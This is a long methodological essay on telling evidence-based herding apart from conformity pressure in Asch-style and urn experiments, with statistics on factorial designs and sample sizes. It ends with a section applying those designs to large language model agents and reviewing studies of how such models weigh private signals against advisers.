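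Deutsch and Gerard may well be right, but the reward changed the students' incentives as well as their sense of belonging. A student who doubted her eyesight could now lose a prize for herself and her group, which could have made her rely more on three people who agreed with one another. She might also have thought the tickets made the others look more carefully. Deutsch and Gerard expected no difference in trust, since the others had seemed motivated to answer correctly in both conditions, but they didn't measure it. It would help to add one condition that offers each student the same tickets for her own accuracy and another that calls the students a group without offering a prize.

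### Writing an answer down changes the next one

Some students wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's. One group wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it clean after each trial, and the experimenters made it clear that nobody else would know what they had written. These students still made about a third fewer errors than students who wrote nothing. Students who wrote on a signed sheet that they would hand in made about three quarters fewer errors than those who wrote nothing, or 1.38 on average.

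Writing answers on an unsigned sheet that students would throw away reduced conformity just as well as writing them on a signed one. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that writing answers down made students feel that others could see them. Students may instead have wanted to be consistent with the earlier answers they could see on the sheet. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

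The effect of writing complicates the claim that the anonymous students were mostly following evidence. Writing an answer down doesn't change what the crowd knows. Students who sincerely thought the crowd was right could have written one answer and then pressed the button for another, but they usually didn't. Perhaps their belief in the crowd was weaker than a slight reluctance to change their minds. But writing can also preserve a student's own evidence. Deutsch and Gerard pointed out that the pad kept students from misremembering their first judgement after seeing the others'. A clear record of what she saw gives a student better grounds for trusting it.

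Asch had also thought that deciding before the first person spoke made his subjects considerably more independent. Many told him they had made a point of doing this, but he had no measurements to confirm the effect.

### What later experiments found

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used the line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, or 25% in the studies that copied Asch's 1956 procedure most closely. Bond and Smith expected less conformity when the majority would not learn the participant's answer, but found no significant difference.

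This is weaker evidence against conformity pressure than it looks. Only 14 of the 133 experiments hid the answers from the majority, and some of those 14 came from the same study, because Bond and Smith entered different conditions of a study separately. In the studies they name, participants believed that the experimenter would still know their answers, as did Asch's participants who wrote their answers down. The comparison is also mostly between different experiments, which differed in other ways. Bond and Smith allowed for several of these differences, such as the size of the majority and the proportion of women, but they couldn't allow for all of them.

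Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, reexamined 125 such experiments and also found broadly similar effects for public and private answers. Only four of the 15 with private answers had put the participant in the same room as the majority, where privacy should matter most. Among participants in separate booths, each additional opponent increased conformity more when answers were private than when they were public. This fits the idea that private answers depend more on evidence, since a larger majority provides more of it. But Bond warns that people can care about their image, including their self-image, even when nobody is watching.

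In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) kept answers public and randomly assigned 210 people, each tested with five scripted peers, to be paid for accuracy or not. According to Adetula, Adetula and colleagues in *Conformity*, everyone received 20 Swiss francs for attending, and one group earned another franc for each correct line. The error rate was 33% without the accuracy payment, close to Asch's figure, and 25% with it.

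A participant who believes the crowd is right has no reason to dissent for a franc, so the payment should mainly affect people who think the crowd is wrong. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 95% chance that her own answer is right and a 5% chance that the crowd's is. Giving the crowd's answer then costs her 90 centimes on average, so she will dissent if she would pay less than that to avoid being the odd one out. On this reading, the drop of eight percentage points comes from people who thought the crowd was wrong but would pay only a little to avoid standing out. The remaining 25% could be people whom the crowd had persuaded, or people who would pay more than a franc to do so. Higher payments would help to tell these groups apart, although a payment may also make people look more carefully at the lines.

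Asch had tried a version of this without money. He told 11 subjects that he would measure the lines with a ruler at the end and show them which answers were wrong. Their error rate was 36.7%, nearly the same as without the warning. The warning gave them a reason to answer correctly but didn't resolve their doubts about whose answers were correct.

Franzen and Mader also found a conformity rate of 38% for political statements. Researchers can't pay participants for accuracy on these statements because there is no correct answer, so to learn what people really think, they have to ask them privately.

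### Ways of getting a private answer

The simplest way to get a private answer is to ask before the participant sees the crowd's answers. This gives a clean record of her own view, but Deutsch and Gerard's results show that it also commits her to that view, so she will probably follow the crowd less. An early answer also doesn't show why she later changes it. If she writes "line 2" and then says "line 3" aloud, she may have learned something from the crowd or given in to it. The early answer is a solo baseline, which an experimenter can get without committing anybody by asking a separate group of people, as Asch did.

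Asking for the private answer after the public one avoids the commitment but creates other problems. A participant who has just said "line 3" in front of everyone may persuade herself that it looked right, or may repeat it to avoid seeming inconsistent. Her private answer then makes her public one look sincere. The bias can also go the other way, because participants might use the private answer to show that they were never fooled, much as Asch's subjects played down how often they had yielded. Since nobody knows which bias is stronger in a given experiment, a private answer given afterwards doesn't give a reliable upper or lower limit on conformity pressure.

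A better design randomly assigns each participant to only one condition, which is to answer alone, to see the crowd's answers and respond privately, or to see them and respond publicly. Nobody answers the same question twice, so participants have no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Using separate groups also prevents one series of answers from affecting the next. Deutsch and Gerard found that students who began with the harder memory series made 5.71 errors in total, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view, apparently because people who had given in once were more likely to do so again. However, this design requires more participants, and the experimenter can't tell which individuals were hiding their views.

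The comparison depends on participants in the private group believing that their answers are private. Leaving their names off is often not enough. In a small group, people may worry that their handwriting or the order in which the experimenter collects the sheets will identify them, and they may care about the experimenter's opinion as much as their peers'. The instructions should say who will see each answer, and the experimenter should ask participants afterwards who they thought could identify theirs. Dropping those who doubted their privacy from the private group alone would make the two groups no longer comparable, because the doubters may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more anxious about what people think. Researchers can avoid having to drop participants by testing the instructions on other people beforehand.

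Experimenters also can't match unsigned answers to what each person saw, or pay people for being right. Code numbers solve both problems, but they give participants a new reason to doubt that they are anonymous.

Survey researchers sometimes use a list experiment, in which no one states the sensitive answer. Half of the participants, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with a fifth statement added, "I thought the group was wrong". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.5, about 60% of people thought the group was wrong.

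This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, then with 100 people in each half, the margin of error on the 60% estimate is about 28 percentage points. Asking all 200 people directly would reduce it to about 7, provided they answered honestly. Someone for whom all five statements are true would also reveal her view by saying "five", so she may say "four" instead. The extra statement may also change how people read the other four. And because the result is a difference between two averages, the method doesn't work for a group as small as an FDA committee.

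## Crossing evidence and audience in one experiment

An experimenter who changes only the audience can still misread the result. If people follow an informed crowd more often when the crowd will see their answers, they may be avoiding disapproval, or they may be thinking harder because someone is watching. Subjects in urn experiments usually follow an informed crowd less often than Bayes' rule recommends, so harder thinking alone could make them follow it more often.

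An uninformed crowd helps tell these explanations apart, because copying it is a mistake. If being watched makes people think harder, they should copy the crowd less, whereas conformity pressure should make them copy it more.

Changing only what the crowd knows doesn't separate informational herding from conformity pressure either. People may find it more awkward to contradict three people who have looked at the evidence than three who have guessed. If everyone answers in public, conformity pressure could explain part of the difference in how often people follow the two crowds. The experimenter therefore has to vary both what the crowd knows and whether people answer in public, in the same experiment.

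### Keeping the crowd's answers equally good

Making everyone answer in public would also change how informative the crowd's answers are. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) found that college students reported different views on sensitive political questions in public than in private, and that their public statements were less informative. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, puts the loss of information at 30 to 50%.

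The urn game shows how large the effect could be. Three people each draw a ball that indicates the correct urn two times in three, and all three say A. A fourth person draws a *b*. If the first three guessed independently, her odds on A are 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 4 to 1. If the second and third only repeated the first person's guess to avoid standing out, the three guesses give her only as much evidence as one ball, and her odds are even.

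If the crowd also answers under pressure, a participant has less reason to treat its answers as evidence, while the pressure on her gives her another reason to follow them. These two effects could cancel out, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the audience made no difference. To prevent this, the experimenter should collect the crowd's answers in private beforehand and tell every participant so. Only the visibility of the participant's own answer should vary.

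### Four groups and a solo baseline

In the simplest version, three people guess privately and independently, and the experimenter pays them for being right. Members of the informed crowd each draw a ball before guessing, while members of the uninformed crowd guess without drawing one. The experimenter then shows a new participant three identical guesses that conflict with her own ball, so every trial is a critical trial. With these urns, and given her ball, the crowd is 80% likely to be right if it is informed and 33% likely if it is not.

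Half of the participants facing each crowd learn that its three members will see their answers next to their names. The others answer under a code number that only a computer can link to their payment. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant to one group, then checks that she knows what the crowd saw and who will see her answer. The participant then answers once.

A fifth group answers in private without seeing any crowd, which provides the solo baseline. A sixth group is also worth adding, whose answers the three will see but who don't know what the three guessed. These participants have an audience but nothing to conform to, so comparing them with the fifth group shows whether being watched changes how often people misread their own ball.

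The following rates in this table are invented.

| | The crowd will see her answer | Nobody will see her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Informed crowd | 60% | 45% |
| Uninformed crowd | 25% | 8% |

Suppose the solo baseline is 5%, whether or not anyone is watching.

In private, people follow the informed crowd 37 points more often than the uninformed one (45 − 8). This difference is the cleanest estimate of informational influence, because nobody can disapprove of their answers. Being seen makes people follow the uninformed crowd 17 points more often (25 − 8), which is the cleanest estimate of conformity pressure because that crowd's guesses are worthless as evidence. Harder thinking can't explain this increase, since it would have made people follow the uninformed crowd less often.

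The interaction measures how much the effect of evidence changes when others are watching:

$$(60-25)-(45-8)=35-37=-2$$

In this example, being seen adds 15 points with the informed crowd and 17 with the uninformed one, so audience and evidence hardly change each other's effects in percentage points.

The 17 points may still understate the pressure from an informed crowd, if people care more about the opinion of informed people. The 15 points don't settle this, because they could combine stronger pressure with the effects of harder thinking, and because people already persuaded by the evidence can't follow the crowd any more than they do. An experimenter should report both figures.

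### Averages and interactions

Researchers often report a single average effect for each change. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, who developed factorial designs for farming experiments. Yates called the average a main effect. In the example, the main effect is 36 points for evidence and 16 for the audience.

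An average is most useful when the two effects it combines are similar. If being seen had raised the rate of following an uninformed crowd by 32 points and had not changed the rate of following an informed one, the average would still be 16, but it would describe neither situation. Walwyn and colleagues therefore urge researchers to choose the effect they want to estimate before they choose the analysis.

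Medical researchers sometimes have good reason to assume that two treatments don't interact. In the ISIS-2 trial, 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The researchers assumed that neither drug altered the other's effect, so they could use all the patients to estimate the effect of each. That assumption is harder to defend here, because the experiment is partly meant to test whether an audience changes how people use evidence.

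Leaving interactions out of the analysis can also produce false findings. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, looked at 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals. Nineteen had ignored interactions, and more than half of the results from those 19 lost statistical significance once the analysis included interactions.

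An interaction can appear on one scale and be nearly absent on another. The informed crowd raises following by 37 percentage points in private (from 8% to 45%) and by 35 in public (from 25% to 60%), but it multiplies the odds of following by 9.4 in private and only 4.5 in public. If either motive is enough to make a person follow, and the two are independent, the other three rates would predict 55% for the informed crowd in public. The invented 60% would then suggest that the motives reinforce each other. Researchers should choose the scale in advance and avoid drawing strong psychological conclusions from a small interaction.

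### How many participants this takes

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives a formula for comparing two groups. For following rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80%. For the audience effect with an uninformed crowd, this gives

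$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.25\times0.75+0.08\times0.92)}{0.17^2}\approx71$$

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 74. Detecting the 37-point evidence effect requires only 19 people per group, so the audience effect determines the size of the experiment.

An interaction needs many more people, because all four groups add noise to it. The sum in the numerator now has four terms, one for each group. To detect an interaction of 10 points, the experimenter needs

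$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.240+0.2475+0.1875+0.0736)}{0.10^2}\approx588$$

That is 2,352 people in all, compared with 284 for the audience effect. Detecting a 2-point interaction would take nearly 14,700 people per group.

With 71 people per group, the chance of detecting a 10-point interaction is about 16%. The estimate would have to exceed 20 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be at least twice the true size, an exaggeration Muralidharan and colleagues warn about. An estimate of −2 from an experiment this small isn't evidence that the interaction is zero either, because the margin of error is about 20 points each way.

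The required sample size also depends on the definition of the interaction. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response*, follow Yates in defining it as half the difference used in the example. A 10-point interaction in the example is therefore 5 points in their formula, and a researcher who entered 10 would recruit only a quarter of the people needed. Pashley and colleagues apply their method to an experiment that sent 96 California lawyers emails from supposed clients whose race, gender and income varied. That experiment had about a 21% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the largest one it found.

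All these numbers refer to independent observations. Twelve answers from one person count as fewer than twelve independent observations, because some people rarely follow and others nearly always do. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, twelve of them carry about as much information as 1.8 independent answers. Participants who influence one another during a session aren't independent either.

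The solo comparison would also need more than 1,000 people in each group to confirm that the 8% for an uninformed crowd in private exceeds the 5% baseline. Most experimenters can only check that the difference isn't large.

### Replacing the crowd with an instrument

Deutsch and Gerard's example of a person who defers to a measuring instrument suggests a useful control, although they didn't test it. An experimenter could show one group the crowd's answers and another group the same evidence as readings from an instrument. If the second group follows the instrument as often as the first follows the crowd, we don't need a social motive to explain why the first group follows.

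The instrument has to be as accurate as the people it replaces. When a participant's own ball points the other way, three agreeing guesses that are each right 63.9% of the time, like the first guesses in Duffy and colleagues' experiment, are about 73% likely to be right. Three agreeing readings from an instrument that is right two times in three are 80% likely to be right. Participants might then follow the instrument more just because it is more accurate. The experimenter should match the instrument's accuracy to what people achieved, tell participants both accuracy rates, and ask how much they trust each source.

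The instrument control is more informative when the experimenter also varies the audience. Being watched might make a participant think harder or worry about looking incompetent, and either could change how often she follows an instrument. But a wish to avoid contradicting people should matter only when the answers come from people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that participants follow the instrument 44% of the time in private and 46% in public. Being watched then adds 2 percentage points with the instrument and 15 with the informed crowd, and the 13-point difference depends on the source being human. Detecting that difference would take about 457 people per group.

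Fear of disapproval may not explain all of those 13 points. The three people in the audience also supplied the answers, so a participant might feel that contradicting them is ruder than contradicting a machine, even if she doesn't expect them to mind. That would still be conformity pressure in the broad sense, since she would be meeting other people's expectations.

If people follow human answers more than equally accurate machine readings even in private, the result is harder to interpret, because they may like agreeing with people or may not believe that the machine is as accurate as the experimenter says. Asking them to rate their trust in each source helps to separate the two explanations, though people can rate a source highly without relying on it.

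### Separating a friend's choice from what the friend owns

In *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) separated learning from other social motives in a field experiment. They worked with a Brazilian brokerage that offered a new investment to 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives. The minimum stake was 2,000 reais, about half the median client's monthly income.

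When someone buys an investment, a friend may learn from the choice and may also want to own what the buyer owns. To separate these effects, a brokerage ran a lottery. A broker called one member of each pair, and if that person wanted the investment, a random draw decided whether they got it. As a result, half of those who had shown they thought the investment was worth buying did not get it. The broker called the other member the same day, and a second random draw decided what that person would be told about the first member.

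| What the second client heard | Clients | Wanted to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the friend | 26 | 42% |
| The friend wanted it but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% |
| The friend wanted it and got it | 28 | 93% |

All 78 of these clients had a friend who wanted the investment, so similar tastes within pairs can't explain the differences. Learning that the friend had chosen it raised demand by about 29 points (*p* = 0.043), and learning that the friend also owned it added another 22 points (*p* = 0.044).

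Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from about 2 to 55 points for the choice and from 1 to 43 for ownership. By the formula above, an experiment would need about 44 clients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting differences this large. With about 26 per group, effects that reach significance are likely to be overestimates.

The 29 points do look like learning. In a survey several months later, the brokerage asked clients to rate their own financial knowledge. Hearing about the friend's choice raised demand by 58 points among those who rated it low, who had more to learn, and had no apparent effect on those who rated it high. But the subgroups were small, and unsure people may also be more open to pressure. Hearing a friend's name could also have made clients pay more attention to the offer. But Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the broker had already described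 the investment by then, and that a name alone wouldn't explain why knowledgeable friends seemed to have more influence.

Among the clients who wanted to buy after hearing that their friend had succeeded, 60% said that earning the same return as the friend was a significant factor, and 44% mentioned being able to talk about the investment together. A person can want either without fearing disapproval, and only 11% of the clients who had heard about their friend worried that other clients would learn of their decision. Attributing the 22 points to conformity pressure would therefore be a mistake.

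The friend's ownership may also have strengthened the evidence. Of the clients who heard that their friend had got the investment, 74% raised their opinion of its quality, compared with 57% of those whose friend had lost the lottery. The difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.23), but the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. Clients whose friend had lost might also have felt guilty about buying, which would make the ownership effect look larger than it was.

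The design lacks a group whose friend owned the investment without having chosen it, for example because the brokerage had given it away at random. Without that group, nobody can calculate the interaction between choice and ownership. Even with it, a ceiling would complicate the calculation, because demand was already 71% with choice alone and ownership could add at most 29 points.

### Separating confidence from returning a favour

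*Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the instrument control with a laboratory study of 60 people. Participants watched a rapid series of 91 dots, marked where the first had appeared, rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and then saw a partner's estimate. On half of the trials they could move their own mark towards the partner's, and on the other half they watched the partner revise.

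Each participant had four partners in turn. Two were supposedly people they had met beforehand and two were computers, but a program generated all four partners' estimates. One "human" and one computer often revised their estimates a long way towards the participant's, while the other two hardly changed theirs. All four made their first estimates in the same way, so none was a better source of information than the others.

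Mahmoodi and colleagues reasoned that people who followed a partner for evidence should move further towards that partner when they were less confident, whoever the partner was. People who felt they ought to return a favour should move further towards a partner who had just moved towards them, but only if they thought the partner was human.

The results fitted both predictions. Revision is the share of the gap to the partner's estimate that the participant closed, and influence is the share that the partner closed on the previous trial. Confidence also has a maximum of 1, which corresponds to a rating of 6.

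| Effect on revision | Human partner | Computer partner |
|---|---|---|
| Own confidence | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| Influence over the partner | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Confidence × influence | −0.21 | −0.03 |

With a human partner and the lowest confidence rating, going from no influence to full influence raised revision by about 0.135 (0.17 − 0.21/6), or 13.5% of the gap. At the highest confidence rating, the predicted effect was slightly negative. With a computer partner, it was close to zero at every confidence level.

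The important comparison is the interaction, which showed that influence mattered more with people than with computers (*p* = 0.01). Participants rated the two human partners as equally accurate, and thought themselves worse at the task than the partner who hardly moved. Someone interested only in accuracy should therefore have moved further towards that partner, but participants moved further towards the one who had given way to them.

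This is good evidence that people are motivated by reciprocity, but reciprocity is only one of many social norms, and a person may return a favour without worrying about being the odd one out. The participants also believed that their partner would see every revised estimate. An experimenter would have to hide some of the revisions from the supposedly human partner to test whether participants returned the favour because the partner would see it.

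Confidence is a less satisfactory measure of informational influence because the experimenters recorded it instead of varying it. With human partners, reciprocity also mattered most when confidence was low, so confidence doesn't reflect informational influence alone. Confidence had much the same effect with a computer partner, which supports treating that effect as informational. But participants weren't told how accurate either kind of partner was, so the computer was not a fully matched comparison.

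Twenty of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier studies had linked to changes of mind, varied with confidence during revision. It reflected the combination of confidence and influence only with human partners. The behaviour already showed that people treated the two kinds of partner differently, so the scans add little to the case for a separate motive.

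### Reading the pattern of results

The table applies only if the groups are large enough to detect the differences and participants understood what the crowd knew and who would see their answers.

| Result | Interpretation | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| The informed crowd has more influence in private, and being seen changes nothing | Informational influence, with no sign of pressure from this audience | Try an audience whose opinion matters more |
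| Being seen raises following of both crowds, and the crowds have equal influence in private | Conformity pressure | Check that participants had understood how good the informed crowd's evidence was |
| The informed crowd has more influence in private, and being seen raises following of both crowds | Both motives, as in the invented example | Report the separate effects before any average |
| Being seen raises following of the informed crowd only | Undecided: harder thinking, or reluctance to contradict people who know something | Add the instrument, seen and unseen |
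| Being seen raises following of the instrument as much as of people | The audience changes how people use evidence or how competent they want to look; no sign of a special wish to agree with people | Compare the two solo groups |
| Being seen lowers following of both crowds | Undecided: a wish to look independent, or to give later people fresh evidence | Use an audience that has no further choices to make |
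| People follow the uninformed crowd more than the solo baseline, even in private | Undecided: a taste for agreement, confusion about what the crowd knew, or doubts about privacy | Replace the crowd with a random device and ask participants what they believed |
| People follow human answers more than equally accurate readings, even in private | Undecided: a taste for agreeing with people, or distrust of the instrument | Ask participants how accurate they think each source is |
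| All four groups follow equally often, well above the solo baseline | Undecided: participants may follow any suggestion, or may have ignored the differences between groups | Test a random suggestion and make the instructions clearer |

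## Giving AI agents an urn task

Researchers can run the same designs on AI agents. Most of these agents are large language models (LLMs), which read a text, called a prompt, and write a continuation. Because an LLM doesn't draw balls from an urn or spend money, the experimenter has to recreate the game in words. This version needs a private signal, a public history, a reward for accuracy and a way to measure the agent's beliefs.

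### Rebuilding the game in words

The private signal is a sentence that appears only in one agent's context. If several agents are running, the experimenter also has to keep it out of their shared memory and messages. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) points out that Asch could rely on his subjects' eyesight to establish that they knew the right answer, whereas researchers who test language models have to establish this another way. With quiz questions, the agent's evidence is whatever it learned in training, and nobody knows how strong that is. In an urn task, the experimenter states the strength of the evidence in the prompt.

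The public history is also text, so the experimenter can write it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* uses scripted peers because live peers' answers would depend on their accuracy, their place in the order and what earlier peers had said, so no two agents would face the same crowd. Scripting loses little, since a model reads other agents' answers as text either way. A live sequence can also stop producing evidence. In the model of *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024), LLM agents who learn from one another end up in a cascade. Scripted guesses should still come from real random draws, so that advisers described as right two times in three are right that often.

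In a sample trial, the prompt tells the agent that a coin toss selected urn A, with two red balls and one blue, or urn B, with two blue and one red. The agent has drawn a blue ball, which no other agent has seen. Three other agents each drew a ball from the same urn, put it back and guessed without seeing anyone else's guess, and all three said A. The prompt asks the agent to name the urn and give the probability that it is A, and offers a point for naming the right one. The correct probability is 80%, as it was for a person facing the informed crowd. Each trial starts in a fresh context, so the agent has no earlier answers to learn from or stay consistent with.

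The labels need as much care as the numbers. LLMs tend to favour options in certain positions, so *LLMs Trust Their Own* spreads the correct answers evenly over the option letters. Colours can matter even more. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had LLMs trade an asset using private coloured signals. In later results (Hansen and Lee, 2026), the agents traded in line with both signals 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but only 50.8% of the time when the colours were reversed.

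Rewards are harder to reproduce with AI agents. The experimenter can promise a reward in the prompt or train the model by reinforcing correct guesses. Training gives the model a real incentive but also changes the agent under study. The size of a promised reward may not matter much. When Hansen and Lee raised it from nothing to a million pounds per unit of the experiment's currency, the share of decisions that matched the private signal went from 97% to 95%.

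However, announcing scoring in the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) ran a two-urn game in which the model sees one chip, learns what colour another participant reports for a second chip, and states how reliable it thinks that participant is. Without scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave an average of 81%. When the prompt announced scoring but the model never learned whether the reports were true, it almost always answered 50%, meaning that a report carries no information. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction, dismissing fewer reports. The solo baseline and all the crowd conditions should therefore use the same wording about scoring.

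To find out what the agent believes, the experimenter can ask for a probability, or run the same prompt many times and count how often the agent says A. The results can differ widely, because an agent that always names the likelier urn says A every time, whether it thinks A is 54% or 99% likely. A third method is to look up the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as its next token (the unit of text it generates). *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to nine models and finds that all of them discounted their earlier beliefs when new evidence appeared in the prompt, giving those beliefs a weight of between 0.20 and 0.65, where 1 would have kept them in full. Token probabilities are less useful if the model reasons in writing first, because it has usually settled on an answer by the time it gives one. The experimenter then has to average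 over many runs.

### Nine models as doctors, lawyers and investors

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave a task of this kind to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the medical version, the model plays a clinician deciding between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, which are equally likely beforehand. It learns one symptom, such as vomiting, that points to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time. It then sees the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, human or AI, who are each right equally often.

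In the legal version, the model plays a defence lawyer choosing between acquittal and conviction, and each piece of evidence is right 55% of the time. In the investment version, it plays an analyst whose evidence is right 70% of the time. Each task had 52 trials, and every model completed each task three times.

When the evidence favoured one answer, the models chose it in 85 to 94% of trials where the evidence was weakest and in nearly all the others. Their stated confidence also rose as the evidence grew stronger. These results are good evidence of informational influence.

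To measure how much each source counted, the researchers estimated information weights from the models' answers. In simplified form, with $x=1$ if the private signal points to answer A and $x=-1$ if it points to B, the equation is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}=\left[w_{\text{private}}\,x+w_{\text{public}}\,(n_{\text{A}}-n_{\text{B}})\right]\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $n_{\text{A}}$ and $n_{\text{B}}$ are the numbers of advisers who chose each answer. Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1.

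| Task | q | Chose own signal's answer in ties | Weight on own signal | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.55 | 40% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 0.667 | 54% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 0.70 | 61% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The legal task stands out because the models gave their advisers about one and a half times the weight that Bayes' rule implies, and sided with them in most ties. People in urn experiments usually make the opposite mistake and give their own ball too much weight. The researchers concluded that high uncertainty brings out a "normative-like" tendency to follow the crowd.

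The 40% figure for ties has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. If that describes the spread among the nine models, the standard error is about 11 points, and 40% is not clearly different from an even split. The ties also provide little independent support for the weights. With weights of 0.81 and 1.55, an agent facing a legal tie gives its own signal's answer a probability of 46%. This is exactly the average confidence the models stated, so both results describe the same four-point shift from an even split.

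This shift could not have led to a worse guess, because in every trial that the task's rules allow, except ties, an agent with these weights favours the same answer as one that follows Bayes' rule. In a tie, both answers are equally good.

The researchers also describe the pattern as universal among the nine models, but their analysis used the same information weights for every model, so it couldn't show whether the weights differed. They base the claim on finding no variation between models in one part of the analysis, which measured whether a model favours the first-listed option regardless of the evidence.

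### Overweighting or misjudged reliability?

The study did not vary the audience or otherwise give disagreement worse consequences in some trials than in others. Any conformity pressure was therefore constant, and the researchers could not estimate it by comparing trials. They instead inferred it from the size of the public weight, reasoning that this weight would not exceed 1 in a model that optimized only for accuracy. That inference holds only if the model treats the prompt's description of the advisers as true.

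Suppose an agent combines evidence perfectly but thinks that each legal expert is slightly better than stated. An expert who is right 55% of the time should shift the log-odds by

$$\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}=0.201$$

With a weight of 1.553, the shift is 1.553 × 0.201 = 0.312. Converting this back into a reliability gives

$$\frac{e^{0.312}}{1+e^{0.312}}=0.577$$

An agent that took each adviser to be right 57.7% of the time would therefore show the same weight without any wish to agree. The weight looks large because evidence at 55% is so weak that a small error in judging it is large in proportion. Rounding has a similar effect, since an agent that should say 55% but prefers round numbers and says 60% doubles the log-odds.

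The same calculation for the other two tasks gives implied adviser reliabilities of 61.3% in the medical task (stated as 66.7%) and 64.6% in the investment task (stated as 70%). The models acted as if the weak advisers were better than stated and the strong ones worse. An agent could produce this pattern by averaging the stated figure with a prior belief that experts are right about 60% of the time. Its estimates for the three tasks would be 57.5%, 63.3% and 65%, all within about two points of the implied figures. Averaging would then explain the change from underweighting to overweighting without a change of motive.

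This is only a rival explanation, because a rule with two adjustable numbers can easily fit three results. It also doesn't explain why the models underweighted the private signals in all three tasks. But it is plausible that a panel of legal experts sounds more than 55% reliable, while "lack of direct evidence" does not.

The wording also matters because each story used a different level of uncertainty (55% in the legal story, 66.7% in the medical story and 70% in the investment story), so a difference between the tasks could come from either the uncertainty or the story. The researchers leave open whether the models have any social motive or simply reproduce patterns in the human text they learned from.

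### Controls that would decide the matter

The instrument control should come first. The experimenter replaces the legal experts with readings from an instrument that is right 55% of the time and changes nothing else. If the agent also gives these readings a weight of about 1.55, it overrates weak evidence whatever the source. The study's comparison between human and AI advisers cannot replace this control, because both kinds of adviser were colleagues on the same panel. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) applies a related idea to existing tests of peer pressure, measuring a "speaker-free floor".

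To tell a 55% belief from a 57.7% belief, the experimenter should compare the probabilities agents state rather than count their choices. Counting choices would take about 5,300 runs in each condition, even if an agent picked each urn with the probability it assigned to that urn.

If the instrument gets a weight near 1 and the experts still get 1.55, the source matters, but the agent may trust experts more than the prompt says it should. The experimenter can check this by asking how reliable each adviser is before asking for a final answer, as Arnold and colleagues did. An agent that answers "58%" when the prompt said "55%" has misjudged the evidence, while one that answers "55%" and still gives the advisers one and a half times the weight they warrant probably has some other reason.

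These answers are worth examining one by one because an average can mislead. In the game that Arnold and colleagues ran, the reporter told the truth 80% of the time, but the prompt didn't say so. GPT-5.6 Terra at low reasoning effort treated the reporter as worthless in 39% of sessions and as perfectly truthful in 59%, yet the average reliability it gave was about 80%. Claude Opus 5 never dismissed a report, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed 73% of them. Advisers also need identical descriptions in every condition, because GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort dismissed 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% from people described as white.

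Running each story at each level of accuracy, for nine combinations in all, would separate the effect of uncertainty from that of subject matter. In one combination the legal experts would be right 70% of the time, and in another the investment analysts would be right 55% of the time. If the high weight stays with the legal experts at every level of accuracy, uncertainty is not the cause.

An uninformed crowd is also useful, as long as the agent knows the crowd is uninformed. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) showed models the unanimous answers of one to nine friends, experts or other LLMs, and made those answers correct half the time. On average the answers carried no information, but the models couldn't know this from the prompt, so they could reasonably expect nine experts to be right more than half the time. In an urn task, the prompt can state that the advisers guessed without drawing a ball.

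None of these controls measures conformity pressure directly, which takes an audience manipulation.

### Agents that ignore the history

A low following rate can be as misleading as a high one. Hansen and Lee took an experiment previously run with financial professionals and repeated it with four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. An asset was worth 0 or 100 if there was news about it, and 50 if there was none. When there was news, traders saw the trading history and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Each agent said what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one. Like Çelen and Kariv's cutoffs, these answers show whether the agent would have acted the same way whatever its signal.

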